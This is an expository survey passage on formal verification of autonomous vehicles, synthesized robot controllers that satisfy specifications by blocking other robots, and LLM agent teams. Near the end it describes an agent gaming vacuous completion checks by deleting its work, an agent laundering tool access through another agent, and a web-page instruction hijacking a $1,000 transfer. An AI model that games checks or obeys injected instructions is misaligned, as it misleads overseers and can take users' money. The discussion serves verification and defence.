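A car is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. Rizaldi and Althoff had similarly argued, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, that a vehicle that provably always obeys traffic law can't be held responsible for a collision.

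*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports the criticism that RSS concentrates on avoiding blame instead of accidents. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to swerve or brake to escape when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. But the car plans its escape assuming the other driver will carry on as before, and it doesn't have to brake harder than *B*.

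The criticism is stronger for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a crossing on green while a pedestrian stands at the red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them, so the researchers conclude that it can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Many drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child, and most people would want an autonomous car to do the same.

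A crash can also happen without anyone involved being responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, the one in front swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its own safe distance. The car in front broke the rules by not doing so, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unclear here, but the theorem still holds because somebody broke the rules.

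### Hidden cars, faulty sensors and excessive caution

The swerving car is one case of a wider problem with things a driver can't see. At a junction where a building blocks the view, a hidden car could always be coming fast enough to make pulling out unsafe. RSS therefore lets drivers assume that hidden traffic stays below some speed limit. This is reasonable, but it adds another parameter to choose, and the guarantee no longer holds if a hidden car exceeds the limit.

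In the swerving-car case, the cautious alternative is to leave enough room to stop for a vehicle hidden by the leader. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as impractical. At 30 metres per second, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² with no delay needs 45 metres to stop, and they say drivers commonly leave much less than that on the highway.

The same objection applies to the 111 metres in the worked example. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the autonomous car would have to drop back each time. Designers can shorten the distance by relying on a computer's faster reactions or on firmer braking. Hasuo also suggests rules that let the car swerve as well as brake, so it needs less room.

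Hasuo also suggests using RSS only as a supervisor. Ordinary driving software controls the car until the car is about to violate the safe distance, and then a simple braking program takes over. Only the switch and the braking program need a proof, which helps a great deal when the ordinary software includes neural networks. But this doesn't shorten the safe distance, so the braking program still takes over at 111 metres.

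The formula also takes its speeds and positions from sensors. If they measure the leader's speed as 33 metres per second when it is really 30, the calculated distance is nearly 12 metres too short. If they miss the leader altogether, no distance is calculated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can test sensing separately on recorded data. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to meet their target of one fatality per billion hours, provided the sensing systems are independent. However, fog or low sun could affect several sensors at once. Hasuo cites later work on rules that tolerate sensing errors.

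Finally, each rule covers only one kind of driving situation, and there are a huge number of situations. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that nobody had published a comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. Hasuo replies that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow, and that a supervisor can already use the rules that exist. In situations without a rule, the vehicle relies on its ordinary software, without a proof of safety.

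### Adding a destination

A car that only avoids collisions may never reach its goal. For example, it may have to pull over at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original RSS rules are necessary for this but not enough. The car could obey every rule by braking for each vehicle in the next lane, yet never find a gap and drive past the stopping place.

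Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its statements, which have four parts:

[*P*] *α* [*Q*] : *S*

If condition *P* is true when the car starts manoeuvre *α*, then the manoeuvre finishes with *Q* true, and *S* is true throughout. *S* is the absence of collisions and *Q* is the goal, so the statement combines a safety property with a liveness property.

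The proof splits the pull-over into separate manoeuvres and works backwards from the last one. To stop at the right place, the car must enter the shoulder early enough and slowly enough. That condition becomes part of the goal for the lane change before it, and so on back to the start, which gives a condition the car can check before it begins. If that condition is false, the proof does not guarantee that the car will reach the shoulder.

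This adds the missing goal but still relies on other drivers, and it makes the proofs longer. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to intersections and again stresses that each driving situation needs its own rule and proof.

### Do real drivers keep the rules?

If the guarantee depends on everyone's compliance, it matters how many drivers comply. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) expresses motorway rules as formulas, based on German law, an international convention and court decisions. It checks the formulas against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly filmed by drones above German motorways.

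Their distance rule gives a driver three seconds to restore the safe distance after another vehicle cuts in. The law on overtaking leaves this exception vague.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
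| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in slow or congested traffic | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

The last three individual scores are not very informative. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that the relevant situations did not occur. Strictly, only the emergency-lane rule passed vacuously, since it applies in congestion or slow traffic and there was none. The bans on stopping and reversing did apply, but drivers rarely do either during a few seconds on a clear motorway. The researchers left out a ninth rule, about making room for vehicles that join the motorway, because the recordings contained no access ramps.

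The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% broke more than one. Tailgaters and speeders were mostly different drivers, perhaps because a driver close behind another car can't go any faster.

More than a third of vehicles failed the safe-distance rule even though its parameters allow short gaps. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which few human drivers could match, and braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. Two cars at 30 metres per second then need a gap of only 11 metres, a tenth of that in the RSS example. Many more vehicles would have failed with the RSS figures. However, the required gap grows quickly when the follower is faster, reaching 42 metres for a car at 35 metres per second behind a lorry at 25.

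One of the printed definitions mistakenly counts a vehicle as braking unnecessarily if "it is slowing down *implies* it is slowing too sharply". Read literally, this includes a car that holds its speed. The definition should use "and" instead of "implies", the same correction needed in the vehicle-speed formula that one of Dokhanchi and colleagues' participants wrote. The 94.93% score suggests that the program used the intended version.

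Other studies also find violations, but the rates depend heavily on what they measure. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that road users in data from the self-driving company Waymo did not strictly follow either the safety-distance rule or the speed limits. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, applied simple thresholds to four large collections of driving data:

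| Threshold | Share of road users past it, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Speed above 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) | 0.84% to 6.34% |
| Less than 2 seconds from a collision at current speed and acceleration | 0.00% to 0.42% |
| Crossing a solid line | 0.04% to 1.76% |

The second row can look inconsistent with the motorway study because the two measure different things. Time to collision assumes that the leader won't brake, so it is infinite for two cars travelling at the same steady speed, even if they are 2 metres apart. RSS allows for the leader braking. The speed figures are also rough, because Kurenkov and colleagues used one limit for every road, and one dataset contained impossible speeds of nearly 100 metres per second.

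So many drivers follow the car in front too closely that present traffic is far from meeting the conditions for the promise of no collisions. One response is to make human drivers comply. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems, so that a human-driven car brakes automatically when the gap becomes dangerous. Its formal guarantee also applies only when every road user complies.

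## Robot controllers generated from specifications: meeting a formula by blocking others

RSS protects a car only if other road users keep the rules, and an ordinary car has little influence over whether they do. Robots sharing a narrow passage have much more influence, because one robot can stop another from doing what the first robot's specification assumes. This matters most when an algorithm generates the controller. A specification of the form "if the others do their part, this robot does its part" is also satisfied if the robot prevents the others from doing theirs, so the algorithm may return a controller that blocks them.

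### From a specification to a controller

Reactive synthesis automatically generates a controller from a specification in temporal logic. The algorithm treats the problem as an endless game between the controller and its environment, which includes sensors, breakdowns and any other robots. In each round, the environment makes a move and the controller responds. The algorithm either finds a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. The controller is correct by construction, but only with respect to the specification.

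A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists. This is a stronger condition than being satisfiable, which takes only a single run on which the specification is true. Two lines simplified from an example in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) show the difference:

G (*clear* → ¬*valid*)

GF (*grant* ∧ *valid*)

The environment decides when to send *clear*, and the controller decides the rest. The first line makes the data invalid whenever *clear* arrives. The second requires the controller to grant access to valid data again and again. The two lines are satisfiable together, since the environment might never send *clear*, but they are not realizable, because an environment that sends *clear* at every step keeps the data invalid forever. Engineers can fix the specification by assuming GF ¬*clear*, which means that steps without *clear* keep recurring.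 The controller can then grant access at those steps.

Beginners often run into this problem. Ma’ayan and Maoz, in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 software students for a semester as they generated controllers for simulated robots and traffic lights. The students saved 599 versions of 88 specifications, and 12% of the specifications they saved were unrealizable.

For unrestricted linear-time logic, synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Robotics researchers therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. According to *Spectra* (2019), which introduces a specification language based on it, GR(1) can express most of the well-known specification patterns. Its core is

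(GF *a₁* ∧ … ∧ GF *aₘ*) → (GF *g₁* ∧ … ∧ GF *gₙ*)

A GR(1) specification requires every goal *g* to keep recurring if every assumption *a* keeps recurring. It also contains starting conditions and safety rules for both the environment and the controller.

Like any implication, this one is true when its "if" part is false. In the chip example, a fault in the model could make that part false by keeping requests from ever occurring. Here the controller itself can make it false, and so avoid having to meet its goals. It can't avoid its safety rules, such as a ban on collisions, in this way. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that those rules bind the controller for as long as the environment meets its own starting conditions and follows its own safety rules, even if a recurring assumption later fails.

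### A corridor with one way out

A small warehouse has a dead-end corridor of two cells, a mouth and a shelf behind it. Two parking bays, A and B, open only onto the mouth. Each cell can hold only one robot. In every turn, robot 2 moves first, and robot 1 moves after seeing where robot 2 has gone. Each can stay put or move to a neighbouring empty cell.

Robot 1 has to keep fetching goods from the shelf and taking them to a bay. The engineers generate a controller for robot 1 only, so robot 2 is part of the environment. Let *free* be true when robot 2 is in a bay, *load* when robot 1 is at the shelf, and *unload* when robot 1 is in a bay. The specification is

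GF *free* → (GF *load* ∧ GF *unload*)

The specification would be unrealizable without the assumption, because robot 2 could stand at the shelf forever. Given the assumption, an obvious controller works. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 is in a bay, then drives in and loads. If robot 2 has meanwhile followed it into the mouth, robot 1 waits for robot 2 to leave, then drives out to the empty bay.

This controller also wins the game:

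1. If robot 2 is at the shelf and the mouth is empty, drive into the mouth and stay there forever.
2. Otherwise, do what the obvious controller does.

The trap closes if robot 2 starts at the shelf and spends one turn there:

| Turn | Robot 2 | Robot 1 | *free* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shelf | bay A | false |
| 1 | stays at the shelf | enters the mouth | false |
| 2 and after | cannot leave | stays in the mouth | false |

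Robot 1 never loads anything, but *free* is false forever, so the assumption fails and the formula doesn't require robot 1 to load. If robot 2 never gets caught at the shelf, the second rule applies and robot 1 does load.

A model checker would pass this controller. A counterexample would be a run on which *free* keeps recurring and one of the goals does not, and no such run exists. The controller also satisfies the ban on collisions, since a parked robot hits nothing. IBM's vacuity checks find no problem either. With a goal replaced by "false", the formula fails on the run where robot 2 leaves at once and stays in a bay, which is a valid witness of robot 1 loading and unloading. With the assumption replaced by "true", the formula fails on the run in the table.

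A branching-time property does expose the trap:

AG EF *free*

Robot 2 must still have some way out from every state the controller can reach. The controller violates this requirement at turn 1. The engineers can't simply add the requirement to the GR(1) specification, because GR(1) formulas describe single runs and the requirement concerns which other runs were possible. They also can't drop the assumption and make GF *free* one of robot 1's goals, because robot 2 might choose to stay at the shelf, so robot 1 couldn't guarantee that goal.

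The problem doesn't depend on who or what writes the controller. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models outperform reactive synthesis tools. It also describes how to split the model checking of a solution into one check per guarantee. Each check tests whether the guarantee holds if all the assumptions do, so a controller that blocks an assumption passes every check.

### Blocking controllers in practice

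*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) contains the closest published case to the corridor. Two robots share a maze of three columns and two rows, and can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two.

The GR(1) synthesis tool slugs produced a controller from this specification. The controlled robot waits for the other robot to pass through to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner, one of the other robot's two goals, and stays there forever. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead.

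A robot can meet its formula by making an assumption false even when no other robot is nearby. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift whose specification included two reasonable assumptions about its station sensor: the reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and after the forklift drives forward, the sensor eventually shows that it has left the station. The generated controller drove forward, and if the forklift was still at the station one step later, it stopped forever. The first assumption then kept the reading constant, which made the second one false.

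Conner and colleagues found a similar fault in assumptions about retrying. One of their test cases is a coffee maker whose grinder sometimes fails, and the engineers want to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A first attempt at the formula is

GF (*start* → X *done*)

This is too weak. It is true at every step on which the controller does not start the grinder, so the grinder can fail every single time as long as the controller does something else between attempts, such as logging the failure. The natural repair is a variable *pending*, which becomes true when grinding starts and stays true until grinding succeeds:

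GF (*pending* → X *done*)

The controller can now meet the formula by never trying again after one failure. *Pending* then stays true, *done* never happens, and the grinder cannot keep the assumption.

Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption and weakening the goal to require that, again and again, either the coffee gets brewed or some action fails. A controller that gives up meets neither condition, so it has to keep trying. In six comparisons across four kinds of task, this version without *pending* was the only one that always produced an executable controller. Its guarantee is weaker, because if some action fails from time to time forever, the controller can meet the goal without ever brewing coffee. Conner and colleagues also search each generated controller for states from which the goal is unreachable, and refuse to deploy it if they find one.

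### Finding and removing the fault

Klein and Pnueli called a specification well-separated if the controller can't force the environment to break the assumptions made about it. To test for this, a tool keeps the assumptions and replaces the controller's goals with the impossible goal GF *false*. If the controller can still win, it must do so by making an assumption fail.

The tool has to test every state the game can reach. In the corridor, robot 1 can't force a win from the start, since robot 2 can escape by leaving at once, but robot 1 can force a win once robot 2 has stayed at the shelf for a turn.

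The test requires solving one more synthesis game, and engineers must still repair the fault themselves. To help them, Maoz and Ringert (2016) compute a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the fault in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*. They tried their tools on 79 specifications and found that the fault was common.

For the corridor, the repair is a longer assumption. With *mouth₁* for "robot 1 is in the mouth", it becomes

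GF (*free* ∨ *mouth₁*)

If robot 1 parks in the mouth, this assumption is true, so robot 1 must still meet its goals and loses the game because it can't. If robot 1 stays out of the mouth, the assumption requires robot 2 to leave eventually. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) advises using only assumptions that some environment can satisfy whatever the system does, and this one follows that advice. The drawback is that engineers have to think of every way one robot can block another, which gets harder with more robots and more doors.

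The students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's class often noticed the fault only when they watched the controller run. At least six of the ten teams reported it. One team had assumed that the robot's engine problem ends in the same step in which the robot reaches its base. But the environment moves first in each step, before the robot's move is determined, so the robot could break the assumption by driving to its base. Moving the repair to the next step fixed the fault. Another team asked the tool to show how the controller could force a violation and got a strategy with over 150 states, which the team found "quite impossible to follow".

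Well-separation also has limits as a test of quality. All the participants found bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated.

Majumdar and colleagues change the algorithm instead of the specification. The standard algorithm accepts a state if the controller can either force the run towards a goal or keep it forever where an assumption is unmet. Theirs accepts the second kind of state only if a goal is still reachable with the environment's help. If the run could reach the goals without meeting some assumption, they add that assumption to the goals, so that the controller must also keep it possible to meet. They call the resulting controllers non-conflicting, meaning that the environment always has a way to meet its recurring assumptions.

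| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every controller in the middle column blocks the other robot. These controllers are small because a parked robot has little to do, so choosing the smallest controller would mean choosing a blocking one. When the researchers let the other robot jump over the controlled one, so that blocking was impossible, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. Most of the difference in size in that maze therefore comes from having to carry out the task. In the 63 × 2 maze, the standard controller grew to 4,938 states and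 the non-conflicting one had 15,465, so carrying out the task explains only about a third of the difference. The new algorithm was also several times slower in both mazes. In theory, both algorithms need a number of symbolic steps that grows with the square of the number of states.

A non-conflicting controller may leave the other robot only one way to reach its goal. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the other robot has to go back and recharge before it continues, but the model doesn't include this need. If the controlled robot has left only the direct route open, it still blocks the other robot. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also generate controllers that never prevent an assumption from being met, and speed up the search for specifications that allow such controllers.

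Inherent vacuity, which Fisman and colleagues defined for specifications in general, is a separate fault in which part of a specification is redundant. For example, GF *free* adds nothing if a safety rule already forces robot 2 out of the corridor within five turns. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that this fault is common in benchmark specifications, and removing the redundant parts can make synthesis much faster. But a check for redundancy would not have found the trap, because GF *free* is essential in the original specification. Without it, robot 1 can't guarantee that it will load.

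### When each robot relies on the other

Robot 2's controller may also be generated, from the same specification as robot 1's but with the robots' roles swapped. This specification requires robot 2 to keep loading and unloading if robot 1 keeps returning to a bay. If robot 1 stays in the mouth and robot 2 stays at the shelf, neither returns to a bay, so both assumptions are false and both specifications hold. Work in the warehouse stops even though each engineering team has a correct proof.

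Non-conflicting controllers don't solve this. In the maze, Majumdar and colleagues' preferred strategy begins by waiting for the other robot to move to the upper row. If the other robot uses the mirrored strategy, both wait in their corners forever. Neither blocks the other, since either could move at any time, but each strategy assumes that the other robot will move, and that assumption is false.

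Neither A nor B follows from "if A then B" and "if B then A". Yet circular reasoning of this kind is sometimes sound, and engineers depend on it whenever two components rely on each other, as the contracts in the air traffic study did.

Circular reasoning, in which each robot's guarantee assumes the other's good behavior, is sound for safety properties if each guarantee reaches one step further than its assumption. Suppose each robot is guaranteed to obey its safety rule through step *n* + 1 if the other has obeyed its own rule through step *n*, and both obey at step 0. If either robot ever broke its rule, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both robots would have obeyed until then, so their guarantees would cover that step too, and neither could have broken its rule. If each robot were guaranteed to obey only at the steps when the other obeys, both could break their rules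 at the same step without violating either guarantee.

The argument fails for "robot 2 keeps leaving the corridor" because a liveness property has no first step at which it becomes false. Adding a deadline solves this problem, as it did for the parcel deliveries. If each robot's specification requires it to leave within ten turns of entering, and to stay out of the corridor's mouth while the other is at the shelf, any violation has a first step and the argument applies again. The engineers then have to show that ten turns are enough for a robot to leave.

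Engineers who control both designs can also generate the two controllers together. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish their method from such cooperative approaches, including assume-guarantee synthesis, because their method doesn't require knowing or dictating the other robot's strategy. A manufacturer that builds the whole fleet may not need to do without that knowledge and control. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a component's environment in a large modular system is often the rest of the same system. In that case, a component that meets its specification by making its environment fail damages the system it belongs to.

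### What a team can ensure

In alternating-time temporal logic, we can state which robots are able to bring something about. The logic adds an operator ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ that names a team. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F *load* means that robot 1 has a strategy that ensures it eventually reaches the shelf, whatever the others do. The table shows whether four formulas hold at the start of the corridor example, where robot 1 is in bay A and robot 2 is at the shelf, about to move.

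| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AF *load* | Robot 1 will load, whatever the two robots do | false, because both may stand still |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F *load* | Robot 1 can ensure that it loads | false, because robot 2 may stay at the shelf |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F *load* | The two robots together can ensure that robot 1 loads | true |
| ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F *free* | Robot 2 can ensure that it gets out | true, if it leaves at once |

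The last formula becomes false once robot 1 has entered the mouth. The third remains true because robot 1 could back out and let robot 2 leave. The blocking controller never makes robot 1 back out, so a team's ability to do something is not evidence that it will.

Realizability is the same kind of claim, that the controller can ensure the specification on its own. The *clear* and *grant* example is satisfiable because the controller and its environment can meet it together, but unrealizable because the controller can't ensure it alone.

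With more than two robots, the choice of team changes the requirement. Suppose the warehouse has a third robot and a third bay, and robot 3 stops in the mouth while robot 2 is at the shelf. EF *free* is true because robot 3 might drive away, but ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F *free* is false because robot 3 might also stay where it is. If robot 2 must never depend on what other robots choose to do, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F *free* has to hold in every reachable state, and the controllers of both robot 1 and robot 3 have to meet that requirement.

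## Teams of language-model agents: formal properties for delegated tasks

The warehouse robots run controllers that an algorithm generated from a formula, but an agent built on a large language model is not generated this way. It reads and writes text and calls other programs, and it can respond differently to the same message on different runs. Developers now combine such agents into teams. To prove anything about a team, one must first find a part of its behaviour that a formula can describe.

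*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) specifies how a system handles tasks: which agent gets each task, in what order, and what happens after a failure. Its running example is a financial planner that a user asks to "create a budget and invest $1,000". A host agent splits the request into subtasks. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment.

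### The host agent and the life of a subtask

In the planner, the host delegates work to other agents through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). The transaction agent reaches the bank's software through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data.

Allegrini and colleagues want properties that cover both MCP and A2A. They argue that researchers have analysed the protocols separately, although the two make different assumptions. MCP treats tools as trusted, while A2A has to cope with agents that may not be, so errors can arise when a workflow uses both. In one of their examples, a reporting agent queries a database through MCP before the data agent has finished confirming through A2A that the data are available, even though each protocol may have worked as designed. A property about the whole workflow would rule this out, and because it doesn't mention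 databases or money, engineers could reuse it for other teams of agents. It should also still hold if the language model changes, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

Their first model describes how the host handles a request:

1. The host's language model works out what the user wants, asking questions if necessary.
2. The host looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry.
3. The language model writes a plan, which lists the subtasks and shows which of them must finish before others can start.
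4. The host starts the subtasks, collects the results and combines them into a reply.

The second model follows a single subtask. It normally goes from CREATED to READY, passing through AWAITING DEPENDENCY if necessary, and then through DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED. After a failure, the host can retry the subtask or pass it to a different agent. If these attempts fail, the subtask ends in ERROR. The user or an outside agent can also cancel it.

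The paper states 16 properties of the host (HP1 to HP16) and 14 of the subtask (TL1 to TL14):

| Model | Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Liveness | 6 | Every request eventually gets a reply |
| Host | Safety | 5 | The investment starts only after the risk calculation has finished |
| Host | Completeness | 1 | Every request leads to a plan or a clarifying question |
| Host | Fairness | 2 | Every call to an outside agent eventually gets a response |
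| Host | Reachability | 2 | The host can reach a state in which it replies |
| Subtask | Liveness | 6 | Every subtask eventually ends in COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED |
| Subtask | Safety | 5 | A subtask becomes COMPLETED only from IN PROGRESS |
| Subtask | Transition constraints | 3 | After a failure with no other agent available, the next state is RETRY SCHEDULED, ERROR or CANCELED |

Allegrini and colleagues propose formulas to verify, but they did not check an implementation against them. In their case study, they argue in prose that particular properties guard against particular attacks, and they report no run of a model checker. They leave deriving models from real code and looking for violations to future work. Several of the formulas need repair before they can be verified.

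### A reply before the money moves

HP11 is meant to stop the host from replying too early. With *all-started* for "the host has started every subtask in the plan", it is

AG (*reply* → *all-started*)

A subtask that has started may still be running. HP10 helps a little, because it lets a subtask start only when everything it depends on has completed. Once all three subtasks have started, the market data and the risk calculation must be finished, and only the investment can still be running. The host may then tell the user that it has invested the $1,000 while the bank is still processing the order or is about to refuse it.

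HP11 also holds if the plan is empty, since "every subtask has started" is true when there are no subtasks. A host that plans nothing and replies "done" therefore satisfies HP11, and none of the other printed properties requires a non-empty plan.

The properties also conflict if a subtask fails permanently. Suppose the data agent can't get the market data. Under HP10, the host then can't start the risk calculation or the investment. Under HP11, it can't reply until both have started, even to tell the user that the request has failed. But HP1 requires a reply to every request, so the host can't satisfy all three properties unless it makes a new plan. The three formulas are satisfiable together, because the data agent might never fail, but the host can't guarantee them without replanning if such a failure is possible.

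HP15 could have exposed this. Its English description requires that it is "always possible" to reach a state in which the host replies, but its formula, EF *reply*, requires only that one run from the starting state reaches such a state. AG EF *reply* would match the English, and it fails when the host gets stuck.

One repair is to distinguish two kinds of reply:

AG (*success-reply* → (*has-subtasks* ∧ *all-completed*))

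AG (*failure-reply* → *some-failed*)

Here *some-failed* means that planning failed or that a subtask ended in ERROR or CANCELED. The host can now report a failure, but only if one has occurred. HP1 accepts either reply. Questions that need no subtasks, such as "what is a budget?", would need a third kind of reply that is not subject to these conditions.

### Calls that nobody answers

HP13 requires every call to another agent to get a response:

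AG (*call* → AF *response*)

HP14 applies the same formula to tool calls made through MCP. Its English version requires the calls to "eventually succeed", but an error message is enough to satisfy the formula.

The host can't guarantee either property, because the response must come from somebody else's server. Both are assumptions about the environment, like the warehouse robot's assumption that the other robot keeps leaving the corridor. Allegrini and colleagues call fairness an assumption, but they list both formulas among the properties to verify. If an engineer uses these formulas to prove that every request gets a reply, the proof no longer applies once the data agent's server hangs.

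As printed, the formula also doesn't connect a response to its call. If the host calls two data agents and only one answers, that response can satisfy the formula for both calls. Numbering the calls and adding a timeout fixes both faults:

AG (*call(c)* → AF (*response(c)* ∨ *timeout(c)*))

The host controls its own timer, so it can guarantee this formula by itself. The same repair works for HP14 and fits the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), senders should set timeouts for all requests and cancel any request that gets no response in time. Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps the advice on timeouts. This is a recommendation, so engineers still have to check that a particular host follows it.

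Choosing a timeout is difficult when a tool may ask the user for approval before it answers, because the call then lasts as long as the user takes. Model Context Protocol's *2260 Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* warns that such delays "may be unbounded". A one-minute limit would cut off a user who needs longer to consider an investment.

A timeout also leaves the host unsure what happened. The bank may have bought the shares just before the connection broke. If the host treats the timeout as a failure, the lifecycle model allows a retry, and the user may end up with $2,000 invested. None of the printed properties forbids this. With *buy* for "the bank carries out this order", the missing requirement is

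AG (*buy* → AX AG ¬*buy*)

where AX means "at the next step, on every path". The host can't guarantee this alone either, since the bank has to recognise a repeated order, for instance by its reference number.

### When the language model decides what is true

HP2 requires the host to work out what the user wants:

AG (*request* → AF *intent-resolved*)

The formula treats *intent-resolved* as a fact, but the host's language model determines when it becomes true. If the model misinterprets "invest $1,000" as "invest $1,000 every month" and moves on to planning, the intent still counts as resolved and HP2 holds.

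No formula over the host's internal states can tell whether the model has understood the user. The software can record what it showed the user and what the user accepted, so a more useful pair of properties is

AG (*request* → AF (*shown* ∨ *failure-reply*))

AG (*pay* → *confirmed*)

*Shown* means that the host has displayed its interpretation in fixed fields, such as the amount, the account and how often to pay. *Confirmed* means that the user has accepted exactly the fields that the payment uses. Without "exactly", the host could get approval for one payment and make another. Users may still click "accept" without reading, and confirming every small action would soon annoy them, so the second property should probably apply only to payments and other actions that are hard to undo. HP1 then needs another timeout, for users who never answer.

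HP12, the only completeness property, has the same weakness. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as a guarantee that the system finds a valid solution if there is one, but the formula only requires each request to lead to a plan or a clarifying question, so even a useless plan satisfies it. HP12 is also redundant, because HP2 requires every request to lead to a resolved intent and HP3 requires every resolved intent to lead to a plan.

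### Order, permission and content

With such repairs, proofs of this kind could establish three useful properties of the planner: the investment never starts before the risk calculation has finished, the host never calls an agent that hasn't passed validation, and every subtask eventually ends. Conventional software can enforce the first two whatever the language models output, and the third as long as every wait has a timeout.

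The proofs wouldn't cover the content of the messages. Suppose the planning agent reports a low risk for a fund that could lose most of its value. If the report has the right format and arrives before the investment starts, the agent has passed validation, and the user gets a reply, the repaired properties and the other printed ones still hold. The paper describes a working planner as one that, among other things, calculates the risk correctly, but no property requires this.

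The permission property, HP9, has a similar limit. It requires every agent to pass a validation module before the host uses it, and the analysis assumes that this module works correctly. Validation includes assessing how the agent behaves, which is much harder than checking that the host requested validation.

HP9 also misses an attack that the paper describes. An agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access, which then uses the tool on its behalf. If both agents have passed validation, HP9 holds. A property that excludes this attack has to specify who gave the order and for what purpose. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* argues that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who commanded it and whether it serves an authorised objective. A $1,000 transfer to a broker is fine if the user asked for it,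 but it is theft if the instruction came from a web page that the data agent read.

Some rules about content are simple enough to check while the system runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that sits between negotiating agents and checks their messages against fixed rules. It is fast enough for live use, but it doesn't prove properties of all possible runs. For the planner, a monitor like this could stop any transfer above the confirmed amount, but it couldn't assess the quality of the risk estimate.

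### Checks that accept empty work

The lifecycle model requires only that a subtask was in progress before it was completed, so the COMPLETED status also depends on a judgment that the work is finished. In practice, either the agent declares the work finished or a separate check examines its output.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls such checks vacuous if they pass when the work is missing or empty. An agent can pass a vacuous check by deleting everything. For example, a check that debits equal credits accepts an empty set of accounts. HP11 likewise passes when the plan is empty. This definition of vacuity is narrower than IBM's, which covers any formula with a part that can be replaced without changing the result.

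Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their own checks wrongly accept bad work. They took outputs that had passed and removed the content but kept the structure, leaving, for instance, a document with headings and no text. The checks accepted 14 of the 60 ruined outputs, or 23.3%. Ten of the 14 passed vacuously, because a rule about "every" item is true when there are no items. With only 60 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 35%. The rate applies to one set of checks and can't be compared with IBM's 20%, which was a share of specifications.

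### A team that misses patients

A team can meet every rule about order and completion and still deliver something unsafe, because each agent finishes its own part and nobody tests the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured the size of this problem by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine.

In the main task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

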